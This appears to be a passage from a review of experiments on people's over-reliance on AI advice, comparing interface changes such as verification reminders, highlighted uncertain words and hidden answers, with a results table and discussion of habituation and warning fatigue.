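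Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 US participants answer each question before seeing advice, then tested three further changes. The tasks were two logic questions from the law-school admission test and two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. The advice came from GPT-4o, and the researchers had prepared it to be good or bad. One group saw a reminder to verify after each piece of advice, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third got the reasoning but had to work out the answer themselves. A control group got ordinary advice. Although its members had already given their own answers, they switched to wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time.

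All three changes reduced this figure, but only the reminder did so without making people reject more right advice. With the reminder, the ratio of right-advice acceptance to wrong-advice acceptance rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). However, this was the only one of twelve such comparisons across the two tasks to reach significance, and the tests appear to be one-tailed, since comparisons with no difference have p-values of about 0.5. The reminder did not reliably improve the ratio in the bean task. It may help with logic, but two questions are too few to be confident of that.

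Hiding the answer is the clearest example of a change that made users more cautious without making them more discerning. With ordinary advice about the beans, 91% of people moved at least slightly towards helpful advice and 85% towards unhelpful advice. When they had to do the last step of the sum themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. Their overall tendency to follow advice weakened (c went from −1.2 to −0.3), but their ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice barely changed (d′ stayed at about 0.3), so they ignored more bad advice because they ignored more advice of both kinds.

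### The results side by side

Each pair of figures in this table compares the ordinary version with the changed one. Changes within a row are more meaningful than differences between rows, because Bo and colleagues count only cases in which the person first disagreed with the advice. The figures for hedges are averages over the hedged and unhedged answers that a group saw. The last row's figures for rejected right answers are the estimate above.

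| What changes | Study and size | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less human-like wording | Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 350 people | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Less human-like tone | *HumT DumT*, over 400,000 examples | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chatbot says it is AI | *CompanionSim*, US raters | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
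| Caller says it is a chatbot | Xu and colleagues, 11,000 drivers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| "I'm not sure, but" | Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people | 67% to about 52% | 12% to about 9% | 64% to 73% |
| "There is uncertainty, but" | Same | 67% to about 60% | 12% to about 11% | 64% to 68%, may be chance |
| Coloured figures in car search | Spatharioti and colleagues, about 40 per version | Not counted directly | Not counted directly | 26% to 53–58% on the hard task, no clear change on the others |
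| One score per answer | Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people | 52% to 55% | 17% to 23% | No clear change |
| A score for each step | Same | 52% to 52% | 17% to 18% | No clear change |
| Shaded words | Same | 52% to 57% | 17% to 11% | No clear change |
| Reminder to verify (logic) | Bo and colleagues, 400 people | 56% to 44% | 34% to 29% | No clear change |
| Highlighted words (logic) | Same | 56% to 38% | 34% to 48% | No clear change |
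| Hidden answer (logic) | Same | 56% to 37% | 34% to 42% | No clear change |
| Obstacles before the advice | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people | 64% to 48% | About 28% to 33% | 56% to 57% |

Colouring uncertain words made people accept more answers in one experiment and fewer in another, although both used the model's word probabilities. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants answered before seeing the advice and could not look anything up, whereas in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, they saw the advice first and had a search panel beside it. Either difference might explain the opposite results. A company that adds such colours therefore cannot predict whether its users will trust the answers more or less.

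The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' logic task also illustrates how much an interface change's value depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 points but increased under-reliance by 14 points. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it helps on balance when more than about 44% of the advice that contradicts the user is wrong. That was true in the experiment, where wrong advice was as common as right advice. It would rarely be true for someone asking a current assistant about unfamiliar subjects.

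### Effort, annoyance and habit

Some of these changes take a lot of time. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, people given a hidden answer about the beans spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given ordinary advice. A 30-second wait would add ten minutes a day for someone who asks 20 questions. The reminder to verify took hardly any extra time and worked at least as well, so effort alone doesn't make people more discerning. If extracting an answer is too much work, people may keep their own.

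Users also like many of these changes less. Bo and colleagues' participants found advice less helpful with any of the three, and highlighting also lowered their ratings of its accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted a design more and wanted to use it more did worse with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by satisfaction scores could therefore pick the one that leaves users least able to catch errors. But if users switch from a careful assistant to a more confident one, they lose the benefit of the careful one.

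Buçinca and colleagues found that their obstacles gave more help to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking. People who dislike hard thinking seem easier to persuade, so they may need the obstacles most even though they benefit less from them.

The biggest uncertainty is whether these changes still help after repeated use. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and the medical experiments took 20 to 25. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a fixed reminder, which safety engineers call alarm fatigue. Anthropic's testers likewise refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, a number a daily user could pass within a week or two.

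One way to delay this is to show warnings only where errors are likely. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Ángel Cabrera and others in which short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved error detection across three kinds of task. A travel assistant whose information about permits and closures is often out of date might, for example, say so when a user asks about closures at Port Royal, but show no warning when they ask how far it is from Kingston. Users would learn to ignore this warning too if most of the marked answers turned out to be right.

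A trial of repeated use would have to include known errors in both the first and tenth weeks, and count the right answers that users reject in each. It would also need to record whether users open a source after a warning. Acceptance figures alone may not distinguish users who stop checking because the assistant has been reliable from those who no longer notice the warning.
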